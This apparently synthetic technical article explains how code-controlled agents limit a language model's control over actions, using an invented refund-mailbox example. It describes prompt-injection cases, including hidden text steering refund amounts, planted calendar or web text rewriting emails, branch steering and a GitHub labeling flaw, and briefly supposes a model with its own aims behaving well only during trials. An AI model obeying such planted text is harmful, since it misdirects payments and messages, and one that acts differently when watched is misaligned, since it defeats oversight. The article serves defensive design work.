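# Language models confined to producing text inside code-controlled agents, and the influence their output keeps

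## What a bounded language model and a deterministic controller are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it. It produces sentences, tables or program code by repeatedly adding the predicted token to the text and predicting the next one. Text is its only output, so when a model appears to send a message or issue a refund, an ordinary program has read the model's text and carried out the action.

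In current usage, an agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task with several steps, often affecting files, accounts or other people. Agents differ in how much the model decides which steps to take. In some designs, an ordinary program, the controller, calls the model, chooses the next step and carries out every action. The model is then a bounded component, which can return text or values to the controller but cannot call tools or choose steps itself.

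Designs of roughly this kind are common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial, and found that 16 relied on workflows whose order the developers had set in advance. In their wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. Pan and colleagues warn against treating these as fixed prevalence figures. Some of the workflows also let the model call tools within a step, so the share that uses bounded components in the strict sense is probably smaller. The teams mostly wanted reliability, and put quality and correctness ahead of security. Whatever security they had was largely a by-product of the restrictions.

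### The usual agent loop

A tool is a function that a program makes available to a model, such as a database search. The program describes its tools in the context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model can then request a call by writing the tool's name and arguments in a prescribed format. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a program then executes the named action, appends the result to the context and feeds the longer context back to the model. Developers call the program that runs this cycle a harness. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application remains responsible for deciding whether to execute a requested call.

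Their paper, which presents a defence named FIDES, also reduces the cycle to a few lines. The loop carries a state σ (at its simplest, the conversation so far), a store of outside data d, and the latest message m. On each pass, a function P takes σ and m and returns an updated state together with one of three actions:

- Query sends the conversation and the list of tools to the model, whose answer becomes the next message.
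- MakeCall runs a tool with given arguments. The tool may change d, and its result becomes the next message.
- Finish returns a final response and stops.

Costa and colleagues call P a planner, although it is ordinary code. Other writers mostly use "planner" for a model that turns a trusted request into steps. The simplest version of P has three rules. If the latest message came from the user or a tool, P queries the model. If the message is the model's request for a tool call, P makes that call with the arguments the model gave. If the message is a plain answer, P finishes.

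Suppose a shop employee asks such an agent to refund a damaged kettle. The first pass queries the model, which outputs a request for an order lookup. The second pass runs the lookup, and the third queries the model again with the order in its context. The model then outputs a payment request, the loop makes the payment, and one more query produces a closing sentence for the employee. Code performs every action, but the three rules include no way to refuse a request, so the model's output determines which tools run, with what arguments, how many times, and when the work ends. The loop also adds each tool result to the context, where a sentence planted by an outsider could affect the next request.

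### A program that calls the model at fixed points

The alternative is to specify the sequence of steps in code. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and compiling a report. A model that controls the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A program with a three-line loop fetches all eight and calls the model only to write the summaries, though these may still be bad.

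Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model cannot close this gap, because small chances of a wrong step compound. If a model picks the right next step with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, it gets 50 in a row right with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. Independence is a rough assumption, since agents sometimes notice a wrong step and repair it. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent completed 93.5% of the web-browser tasks and 80.0% of those spanning several applications. The same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 78.5% and 60.2% on the public leaderboard, with far more steps allowed. These results are encouraging, but Qi and colleagues report no run that separates the effect of moving the loop into code from the effect of their other engineering.

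Their design also gives the model more freedom than a bounded component has, because a model call may use tools and the program may branch on the model's choice of the next stage. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) divides the work similarly. The code determines when to call the model and what limits apply to its output, while the model works out how to do the sub-task. The paper's example of a clear instruction is a condition that tests whether memory usage exceeds 0.9. That condition has only one reading, but if a model supplied the usage figure, the model's output would determine which branch the program takes.

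*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much the model's output controls program flow. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on the flow. At successive higher levels, it determines which branch runs, then which function is called and with what arguments, then whether the loop continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. The scale is useful for a first classification, but a system can fit two levels at once.

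### The refund mailbox

An invented example will make the terms concrete. A shop receives 1,000 emails a day at its refund address. For each one, a program calls a language model with the shop's instructions and the text of the email, and the model returns four things:

- one of four categories (refund request, delivery question, product question, other)
- a six-digit order number
- an amount from $1 to $200
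- a reply of up to 200 tokens

This is structured output: the software that runs the model forces its output to fit a declared format, here a record with four typed fields. The format rules out a fifth category or an amount of $900. It does not make the category or the amount correct. The controller then does the rest:

```
for email in mailbox:
    out = model(instructions, email)
    if out.category == "refund request":
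        if out.amount <= 50:
            pay(card_used_for(out.order), out.amount)
        else:
            pass_to_person(email, out)
    send(email.sender, out.reply)
```

Refunds of up to $50 go automatically to the card used for the order. Larger ones go to a person for review. The reply goes out either way, so a customer can be promised $150 before anyone at the shop has looked at the claim. This first version does not compare the refund with the price of the order or check that the person who sent the email placed the order.

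Two of these steps, the payment and the reply, are consequential actions, meaning they have effects outside the program. The reply is easy to overlook. The mailbox fails two requirements that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets for a model that has read untrusted text. The model should be unable to trigger consequential actions, and its output should pose no risk further downstream, for instance through a link that leaks private information.

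### Control flow, data flow and residual control

Control flow covers which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow covers how values pass from one step to another, including into conditions and call arguments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words and stresses that fixing control flow does not protect data flow. The paper is about agents that operate a screen, but the distinction applies unchanged to the mailbox.

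The shop's programmer set the mailbox's control flow in advance by writing the loop. No email can make the program delete an order or pay twice for one message, because no line of the code does either. But the values in the data flow still vary with each email. The category and the amount go into conditions, the order number and the amount go into the payment, and the reply goes to the customer in full.

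The boundary between model and controller is slightly less clear when the code uses the model's output in a condition. The list of possible paths is fixed, but the path taken depends on what the model returned. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that untrusted data can steer execution among existing branches but cannot introduce new ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties. A system has control-flow integrity if every action it executes belongs to the plan authorised in advance. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot influence which authorised branch runs or set the security-critical parameters of outside actions. By these definitions, the mailbox has control-flow integrity but not data-flow integrity.

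Residual control is the influence that model output still has on which actions happen, and with what values, after code has taken over the routing. It is considerable in the mailbox. Suppose a customer is owed $12. If the model returns 48, the shop pays $48. If it returns 51, the shop pays nothing until a person has reviewed the case. If it returns "delivery question", the customer gets a reply and no money. The programmer wrote all three outcomes into the code, but the model's output determines which one happens. On the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, the category makes the mailbox a router, which is the second-lowest level. The amount gives the model half of the next level's control, because the model fills in an argument but doesn't choose the function.

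### What "deterministic" covers

A step is deterministic if the same state and the same input always give the same next state. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write this as

s<sub>k+1</sub> = f<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>)

where s<sub>k</sub> is the state before step k and x<sub>k</sub> the input to it. The mailbox's controller meets this definition as long as x<sub>k</sub> includes the record that the model returned. Given the same email, the same order database and the same four values, the program takes the same path and makes the same payment. Take the model's record out of the input and the property fails, because the same email may yield a different record tomorrow.

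Setting the model's temperature to zero does not always remove this variation. Temperature governs how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which 1,000 answers to a single prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, all generated at temperature zero, included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

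The answers differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This changes the sums very slightly, which is enough to change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. After He replaced the routines with ones that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

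This kind of variation can affect an agent's actions as well as its wording. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives results for 20 questions, each given to an agent five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 70B produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions per question and GPT-5 produced 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each produced one. The sample is small and the models are no longer recent, so the ranking matters less than the fact that some models varied.

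Routing in code leaves less room for such differences. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) traced the variation that remained under a strict harness to the wording of a free-text plan that the model wrote before execution. Whether this variation matters depends on what later steps do with it, so Mandl and colleagues ask which differences survive into later processing, rather than whether two outputs are identical. Two mailbox replies that open with different greetings lead to the same payment. Changing the amount from $50 to $51 is a smaller difference than most changes of greeting, but it sends the case to a person instead of triggering a payment.

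A shop that needs to reconstruct a past decision can record the model's outputs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every model and tool response and serves the stored copies when someone replays the run, so the replay matches the original even if the model would not produce the same outputs again. Replay is good for audits and for finding bugs in the controller, but it doesn't show how the model will handle the next email. A perfectly repeatable model would not necessarily be safe either, because it could return the same wrong amount every time, and an attacker with access to a copy could test versions of an email on it until one worked.

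### Three sources of a bad output

An outside attacker may have caused it through prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes the model depart from its assigned task. A customer whose order cost $12 might add a line in white type telling the model to enter $50. Costa and colleagues, like many others who write about such attacks, assume that the user's message is trustworthy and that the hostile text arrives later, in data fetched by a tool. The mailbox has no such trusted user, because strangers write everything the model reads except the shop's instructions.

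The model may also simply have made a mistake. It might read an invoice number as an order number, or the price of a whole order as the price of one broken cup. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all the data are trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

Lastly, training could leave the model with a tendency to pursue some result that neither its developer nor the shop wanted. It might then return a false value even if nothing in the email prompted it to. Costa and colleagues don't consider this possibility because they treat the language model as trusted in their threat model.

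Which precautions help depends heavily on the source of a wrong output. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in emails may stop some attackers but does nothing about a misread invoice. A trial on last month's mail gives a fair estimate of honest errors, but attackers will send different emails, and a model with aims of its own might behave well only during the trial. The controller receives the same four fields in every case, and nothing in an amount of $48 shows how it was produced.

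That is a reason to start from the assumption in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which treats the model as an arbitrary function. For the mailbox, this means that any email may produce any record the format allows, and the shop's guarantees must hold for all of them. The assumption covers all three sources at once. It is also very pessimistic, since most records will be right, and it doesn't estimate how often money will go astray. To estimate that, the shop would need a separate error rate for each source.

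## Choosing which decisions the code makes

A wrong output does damage only through the decisions that depend on it, so the builder of an agent first has to choose which decisions will. For some tasks, a programmer can list every step before seeing the data, but for others the right steps depend on what the data contains, so something has to read it before the program can continue.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

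Costa and colleagues turn this difference into a definition. They describe a task t by a request, a list of tools and a set D of states that the outside data could be in at the start, such as all the inboxes a user might have. For each starting state d, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that would complete the task. Queries to the model don't count as actions here. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every starting state:

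⋂<sub>d∈D</sub> ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

Otherwise it is data-dependent.

In one of their examples, an assistant must read the top three emails in an inbox and send them on as a message in Slack, a workplace chat service. This task is data-independent because it takes one call to read and one call to send, whatever the emails contain. In another, the assistant must check the three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. This task is data-dependent because the assistant should make the calendar call only if the emails contain a request.

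A request to summarise the emails and send the summary looks like a borderline case, since a model has to read them. Costa and colleagues class it as data-independent, because a separate model can write the summary as one of the steps and the steps stay the same. They sorted the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal errands, in this way:

| Environment | Same steps, no separate model needed | Same steps, a separate model reads the data | Steps depend on the data |
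|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

For a data-independent task, the builder can fix the steps in advance and make sure that no condition reads a model's output. A data-dependent task needs at least one condition that reads the data, but the value it reads need not come from a model. For example, ordinary code can look up a price in a database.

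The refund mailbox is data-dependent, because a complaint about a broken kettle may call for a payment and a question about delivery does not. As long as customers write in free text, a model or a person has to tell the two apart. The shop's database holds the price of every order, so code could set the amount of a full refund, and only partial refunds would require interpreting the email. If customers instead chose a reason from a menu on a web form, code could also determine the category, though customers could no longer explain themselves in an email.

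Whether a task counts as data-dependent also depends on how much each tool does. *Blueprint First, Model Second* recommends composite tools that run several operations internally, and reports a retail case in which they cut the number of tool calls from 11 to 2. If the shop built a single "handle refund email" tool, its task would count as data-independent because each email would need one call, but the decision whether to pay would still be made inside the tool. It is safer to apply the definition to the consequential actions than to the functions that wrap them.

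### Fixed programs

In the design with the least model involvement, a model drafts a program, developers validate it, and the program then runs without any model. Mandl and colleagues treat this as a limiting case and recommend checking whether it would be enough before giving a step to a model at runtime.

*Blueprint First* keeps a model in the running program but confines it to a few places. One of its two production examples diagnoses Java programs that have run out of memory. Engineers used to follow a written procedure by hand, and the program now works through the same procedure:

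1. It finds the failing process and checks that its server no longer receives customer traffic.
2. It copies the process's memory to a file.
3. It analyses the copy and searches the logs in parallel, then cross-references the findings.
4. It looks for similar cases in a database of past incidents.
5. It calls a model to explain the probable cause and calls it again to suggest a remedy.
6. It produces a draft ticket, which an engineer reviews.

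The model's text goes only into the draft, and no code acts on it. It could still do harm, because a busy engineer may accept a convincing but wrong diagnosis. The check in the first step prevents a different accident. Copying the memory briefly freezes the process, which customers notice if the server is still in use. This happened about six times a quarter until the developers added the check. The check is an ordinary precondition and would work just as well with a careless engineer or an agent that chose its own steps.

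Qi and colleagues make a stronger claim for LLM-as-Code. They write that the model reasons freely within each call but "cannot alter the program's execution path". This is true if none of the program's conditions depend on model output, because there is then only one path when everything else stays the same. If k yes-or-no conditions depend on it, the model's answers can select among as many as 2<sup>k</sup> paths. The mailbox has two such conditions, one on the category and one on the amount. They produce three paths rather than four, because the program checks the amount only after it has found a refund request.

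Qi and colleagues acknowledge that k can be above zero, since the program may branch on the model's choice of the next stage. The open-ended search for security problems that they describe is an agent loop with a cap. The program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model decides what to do at each step. If the model can use tools inside a call, it could also send a message or delete a file without passing through any condition in the program. The weaker claim that the model cannot add a stage the program doesn't contain, or run a loop past its limit, still holds.

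Some conditions that depend on model output are easy to miss in a review. If the controller rejects a badly formatted answer and asks again, the answer's format has affected the path. If it loops over a list the model returned, the list's length determines how many times the loop runs. Qi and colleagues point out that a unit test can fix the model's reply in advance and check what the surrounding function does. A tester can use the same technique to test their claim by feeding the program many different valid replies, recording which lines run each time, and looking for differences.

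### State machines

A state machine puts all the possible transitions in one place. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, define one for language models as six parts, ⟨S, s<sub>0</sub>, F, δ, Γ, Ω⟩:

- S is the set of states, each of which stands for a phase of the work, such as exploring a database or dealing with an error.
- s<sub>0</sub> is the state in which the process starts.
- F is the set of final states, in which it ends.
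- δ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the history of messages and returns the next state, so δ: S × Γ* → S, where Γ* stands for the possible histories.
- Γ is the set of possible messages, including prompts, model responses and results from tools.
- Ω is the set of output functions. Each one takes the history and produces a new message by calling a model, running a tool or returning a fixed prompt.

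When the program enters a state, it runs that state's output functions in order and appends each new message to the history. It then applies the transition function δ to find the next state. It stops at a final state or after a maximum number of transitions.

The model's influence on the path depends on δ, and Wu and colleagues allow two kinds of transition. Code can search the latest message for a fixed string such as "Error", or a model can read the history and judge, for example, whether the problem is solved. The second kind openly lets a model choose the next state, but string matching can do so too, less obviously. In their database example, the model writes a command, and code does the string matching that selects the next state. A successful command to describe a table leads to the state for solving the problem, and a successful command to retrieve data leads to the state for verifying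 the answer.

A state machine therefore doesn't guarantee that code makes the decisions, but δ lists every decision, which makes them easier to review. For the mailbox, a reviewer could go through the transitions from "email read" to "paid", "waiting for a person" and "no refund", and mark each one that depends on a value from the model. The same search would take much longer in a long program with nested functions.

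### Six patterns for untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from security, and propose six patterns for models that read untrusted text. Builders can combine them.

The map-reduce pattern gives the model very little to select. A separate model call reads each document and returns a small result, and a later step combines the results. In the paper's example, an assistant must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. One call per file returns true or false. A malicious file can make its own call return true, but it cannot change the answer for another file or make the assistant send other files. The combining step can use either no model or one that receives only results in a strict format, such as numbers. The mailbox already works like the first half of this pattern, because each email gets its own call. If the shop put several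 emails into one call to save money, a hostile email could alter other customers' refunds.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never receives their results. A customer service chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or point to the settings for passwords and payment details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call such agents immune to prompt injection, because a tool's output can't carry an attack back to the model. The request itself can still contain an attack, but this hardly matters for the chatbot, because a successful attacker only gets a link to their own last order. The protection comes mainly from having harmless actions on the list. The mailbox is close to an action selector too, but its list includes a payment, and strangers write the requests.

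Context minimization removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds a passage meant to obtain a large discount. A model turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's message, and a model writes the answer from the query's results. The passage can influence the query but cannot directly affect the answer. The shop could generate its replies the same way, using a second model call that receives the order record and the controller's decision but not the email. Customers could no longer dictate the wording of a reply, and the shop would be less likely to promise a refund too early. The replies would also be less personal, since the second call would not include the customer's story.

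The remaining patterns let a model choose the steps, but only before any untrusted text can reach it. The simplest is plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The planner, which has read only this request, lists two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, with the body to be filled in later. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but can rewrite the whole body of the email. The planner also cannot revise the list after reading the calendar, so the pattern suits only tasks whose steps don't depend on the data.

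The dual model pattern adds a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The planner might use it to find an email address in a document. Ordinary code stores the answer under a name such as $VAR and passes only that name to the planner, which then requests an email to $VAR. The code inserts the real address when it makes the call. No instruction in the document reaches the planner, but the address came from the document, so an attacker may have chosen who receives the email. Integrity labels deal with this problem by recording whether a value depends on an untrusted source.

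Keeping data away from the planner makes some tasks harder or impossible. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and with no attacks or security checks. The usual agent loop completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks. A planner that could handle tool results only by name completed 38.1%, and one that could also question a quarantined model and open individual values completed 63.8%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble using variables correctly, so newer models may lose less. The task classes are only a rough guide, since the planner that saw only names completed 43% of the travel tasks, even though none of those tasks are classified as solvable without a separate model.

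Code-then-execute lets the model decide the most. The planner writes an entire program, which can call tools and quarantined models. In the schedule example, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe. An attacker can again change the content of that email. The program can contain conditions, so this pattern also covers tasks that depend on data, such as creating an event only if an incoming email asks for a meeting. False data in the incoming email can then determine which branch runs, which is called branch steering.

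A program that a model writes afresh for each request also hasn't been tested by developers beforehand. Qi and colleagues note that a system will carry out a plan even if it is wrong or incomplete. A planner's misunderstanding therefore becomes part of the control flow, even when no attacker is involved.

### A shipped example: GitHub's staged writes

GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, has built a system that lets the model choose what it reads but restricts what it can change. The system runs agents on a repository (a project's files and their history), where they might sort new bug reports or propose corrections to the documentation. The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse its legitimate channels.

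The agent works in an isolated container, with read-only access to the repository and without access tokens. If it wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it submits a request to a component called safe outputs, which stores the request. After the agent has finished, ordinary code processes everything in the store:

- It discards operations of any type that the workflow's author has not allowed.
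- It enforces limits on their number, such as at most three proposed code changes per run.
- It cleans the content, for example by removing web addresses and secrets.

Separate jobs with their own permissions then carry out the remaining requests, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify outside state. The agent can still affect that state indirectly, by choosing among the allowed operations and writing their content. For example, an entirely false comment may pass the filters if it contains no links or secrets.

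Model output can also affect what happens after the run. GitHub's *Example* page on repository maintenance recommends an agent that classifies every new issue and proposed change, routes the work, and acts as a gate for later agents that modify code. Its classification has the same role as the category in the mailbox. Workflow authors can also grant direct write permissions or add their own jobs, which GitHub describes as separate trust boundaries, so a reviewer would have to check those independently.

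The post describing the architecture gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how well the filters work. Staging does have a clear advantage over the mailbox's loop, which pays each refund before reading the next email. If the shop collected the proposed refunds and processed them together, the code could detect two claims for the same order or an unusual number of claims in one day, though customers would wait a little longer for their money.

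### What tests of reliability and cost have found

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from developers testing their own systems. *Blueprint First* reports the most detailed experiment, using TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which systems plan itineraries from a database of transport, hotels and restaurants. Each itinerary must meet the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and some common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city and not repeating a restaurant. The developers wrote the common-sense rules into the program and left bounded choices, such as picking a suitable restaurant, to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 in every system, 35.56% of the program's itineraries met all the requirements and rules, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several model agents cooperate, and 10.40% for an ordinary agent loop. The program averaged 10.2 steps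 and the loop averaged 14.0.

The improvement was mainly on the rules that the code enforced. The program's itineraries met every common-sense rule in 54.44% of cases, compared with 31.00% for ATLAS. They met every explicit requirement in 38.89% of cases, slightly less than the 42.00% for ATLAS. The developers explain that they focused the program's structure on the common-sense rules.

The program still did better after the developers put all 13 of its constraints into the competing systems' prompts, which suggests that its lead didn't come only from having more rules. On 100 tasks, the program scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and the agent loop 17.0. A likely reason is that a model can break a rule it has read, but it can't choose a restaurant twice if code removes visited ones from the list.

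However, several of the figures are inconsistent. The paper counts 11 common-sense violations in 1,000 itineraries, but if only 54.44% of them met every rule, at least 455 must have broken one. The program's three pass rates are also exact multiples of 1/180, which matches the benchmark's validation set of 180 tasks. The paper reports using the 1,000-task test set, so the systems may not have faced the same tasks. The scores in the 100-task experiment are supposed to average the shares of common-sense and explicit constraints that each itinerary met. In the main results, the program met 92.71% of the common-sense constraints, which would give it about 46 points even if it failed every explicit one. The direction of the result is plausible, but a builder shouldn't rely on its size.

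The same developers also tested their program and the agent loop on two text-based simulations. The program completed 97.0% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and the loop 91.0%, though the program took more steps (16.8 against 14.0). On 30 science experiments from ScienceWorld, the program solved 17 and the loop 13. As expected for data-dependent tasks, both failed on several kinds of experiment that required discoveries no fixed procedure could anticipate. In production, memory faults took about five minutes to reach a reviewed draft instead of 30, and engineers accepted around 60% of the drafts unchanged. These figures are encouraging, but they don't include medians and come from before-and-after comparisons without a control group.

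The evidence for LLM-as-Code is the OSWorld comparison already described. Qi and colleagues report overall scores of 86.8% against 72.1%, but the scores for each type of task are more useful, because no single weighting of the three types produces both overall scores. They allowed their agent 15 steps and the comparison systems 100, but a step in one design may involve more model calls than a step in another.

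Qi and colleagues' case for lower cost rests mainly on context length. If each step of an agent loop adds *a* tokens and the model rereads the whole history every time, it reads *a*·*n*(*n*+1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 1,000 tokens per step and 50 steps, that makes 1,275,000. In LLM-as-Code, a call receives the context of the functions that called it and short summaries of finished work, so its input depends on how deeply the calls are nested. If each of the 50 calls read 3,000 tokens, the total would be 150,000. Qi and colleagues publish no token counts or prices to show how much this saves in practice.

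Wu and colleagues did measure cost, though with models that are now long out of date. They ran 1,034 database questions from a benchmark called InterCode:

| Method | Success, GPT-3.5 | Cost, GPT-3.5 | Success, GPT-4 | Cost, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | 50.68% | $17.70 | 60.16% | $147 |
| Agent loop with an improved prompt | 57.74% | $18.10 | 57.93% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.73% | $3.82 | 69.34% | $36 |

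The improved prompt demonstrated much the same workflow that StateFlow built into its states. With GPT-3.5 it achieved about half of StateFlow's gain, and with GPT-4 it made the results slightly worse. Most of the cost saving came from shorter prompts. The loop sent 2,043 tokens of instructions and worked examples with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had 400. A builder could shorten prompts in other designs too, so the cost figures are weak evidence for state machines themselves.

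An agent can complete more tasks without behaving the same way each time, and the evidence on repeatability is mixed. Mandl and colleagues cite *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, which tested two small open models on two invented tasks, calculating credit losses and classifying legal clauses. The first version of the harness used a state machine, forced the model to use a single tool in each state, validated its outputs and allowed a limited number of retries. Across the four combinations of model and task, exact repeatability improved in one, got worse in two and did not change significantly in the other. According to Mandl and colleagues, most combinations became fully repeatable only after the harness also checked the model's plan against a fixed schema before calling any tool.

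Four combinations are too few to show how often a state machine makes repeatability worse. They show that a builder can't assume repeatability will improve, and that the form of the values passed between steps can matter as much as the order of the steps. A builder can measure the effect of a change on a particular system by running the same inputs several times before and after it.

### Decisions that could go either way

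Some decisions remain that either a model or code could make. Mandl and colleagues suggest considering how easily the system can check a result and whether it can undo the effect:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, with spot checks or a later review |
| Irreversible | Give it little freedom and check strictly before the effect | Have a person approve, or use no model at runtime |

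They have not tested this scheme, but it helps separate the parts of a refund decision. Code can check that an order exists and that the refund does not exceed its price. It cannot check whether the kettle arrived broken, and the shop may never recover money it has paid out, so the scheme would send every refund to a person. The scheme leaves out the size of the loss, which the shop's $50 limit takes into account. Paying a few false $12 claims may cost less than having staff read every email, if an attacker cannot repeat the same claim hundreds of times.

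## Tracing the routes from model output to action

A reviewer needs to know everything a model's output can affect before deciding how much freedom that output can safely have. These effects are hard to trace by reading the code from top to bottom. In the refund mailbox, the amount goes into a condition, a payment and a message to a staff member within a few lines. In a larger program, the same value might pass through several files and a database before anything acts on it.

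Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The reviewer therefore can't judge the danger from the text alone and has to trace each value to the point where it affects an action.

### A tracing procedure

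Security engineers use taint analysis to trace such routes. They mark the values that an outsider can influence, follow the marks through the program, and report any that reach a sensitive operation without passing an adequate check. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to programs that call language models. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated workflows when something happens in its repository, for example when someone reports a bug. If marked text enters a model's prompt, the paper's tool, TaintAWI, marks every output of that call too. A model may ignore most of what it reads, but the rule is deliberately pessimistic because nobody can tell from the code which parts the model will ignore.

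With that rule, TaintAWI flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows, and Wang and colleagues judged 496 of them exploitable after reviewing each one by hand. Without it, the tool found only 103 of the 496. Four other scanners, none of which followed model outputs into later steps, found between 66 and 78. The comparison favours TaintAWI because it counts only cases that TaintAWI found. A sample of 400 alerts raised only by the other scanners contained 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

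For a program the size of the mailbox, a reviewer can do the tracing by hand:

1. List every call to a model, including calls inside libraries and tools. For each call, write down every field it returns and anything else the program can observe about it, such as whether it failed and how long it took.
2. Find every line that reads one of these values, and follow the value through new names, files and messages between programs.
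3. If a condition reads the value, follow everything that differs between the branches. If another model reads it, follow all of that model's outputs. If the program stores it, find every later run that reads the store.
4. Stop when the value reaches a consequential action or when nothing reads it any more. Record which part of the action it determines.
5. Note each check along the way and exactly what it compares.

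Working backwards from each payment or message to the values it depends on is a cheap way to catch omissions.

This procedure starts from the model's output, whereas TaintAWI starts from text that outsiders can write and drops any path that only trusted users can trigger. For this reason, TaintAWI dropped 362 of the 881 workflows in which it had found a path. That makes sense when searching for attacks, but a model can also give a wrong answer to a trusted user, so this procedure keeps those paths.

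### Conditions that select a branch

A condition turns a value into a choice, and the value itself may then disappear from the program. Suppose the shop adds these lines to the mailbox:

```
if out.category == "refund request":
    queue = "payments"
else:
    queue = "general"
```

The variable `queue` only ever holds one of two words that the programmer wrote, so a search for copies of the model's output would miss it. Any later code that reads `queue` still acts on the model's category. Wang and colleagues' propagation rules follow data flows, so a reviewer who uses them should add the rule for conditions in step 3.

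The list should also include actions that don't happen. If the model classes a valid claim as a delivery question, no payment is made, so a reviewer who checks a sample of payments will never see the claim. Branch steering or an unintentional misreading of the email can cause this error.

### Arguments of a fixed call

Even when no condition reads the model's output, the output can fill in the details of a call that the program was always going to make. The schedule example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss, shows how much room this leaves. In slightly different notation, the planner's program is:

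```
entries = read_calendar(today)
body = model("format as a schedule", entries)
send_email("John Doe", body)
```

The recipient is fixed, but a model writes the message body after reading every calendar entry, including any that other people added. Even if the program executes the approved plan exactly, John Doe might receive a schedule with a meeting missing, or a request to approve an invoice, from an employee's real account.

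*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar case in which the plan is to find a company's latest report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can put a phishing message into that email. Both examples are illustrations, and neither paper measures how often such an attack succeeds, but the program makes such an attack possible.

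Short arguments can matter more than long ones, particularly if they identify the person or object that the call affects. Wang and colleagues found an example in an official sample workflow for Google's Gemini command-line tool. The workflow gave the model a batch of bug reports (GitHub "issues") and asked for each report's number and the labels it should have. Ordinary code then applied the labels. The code checked that the labels were valid but not that the report number belonged to the batch, so text in one report could cause the program to relabel a different one. More than 100 other workflows had copied the sample or a close variant. Google corrected the sample after the researchers reported the flaw.

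The mailbox has the same gap. If the model swaps two digits of the order number and the result is another customer's order number, that customer receives the refund. Checking that the number fits the declared format and that the order exists would not catch the mistake. The code would also have to check that the order belongs to the person who sent the email.

Web developers have long called this kind of flaw an insecure direct object reference, in which a program accepts an identifier without checking whether the requester may use it. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) include a version in which a model supplies the identifier. They argue that the model usually doesn't create such weaknesses, but gives outsiders a new way to reach them.

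### Text that another program interprets

Many programs treat some text as instructions. A database executes queries, a shell (the program that runs typed commands) gives quotation marks and semicolons a special meaning, and a web browser runs scripts in a page. If the controller passes model output to one of these programs, the text can cause an action that appears nowhere in the controller's code.

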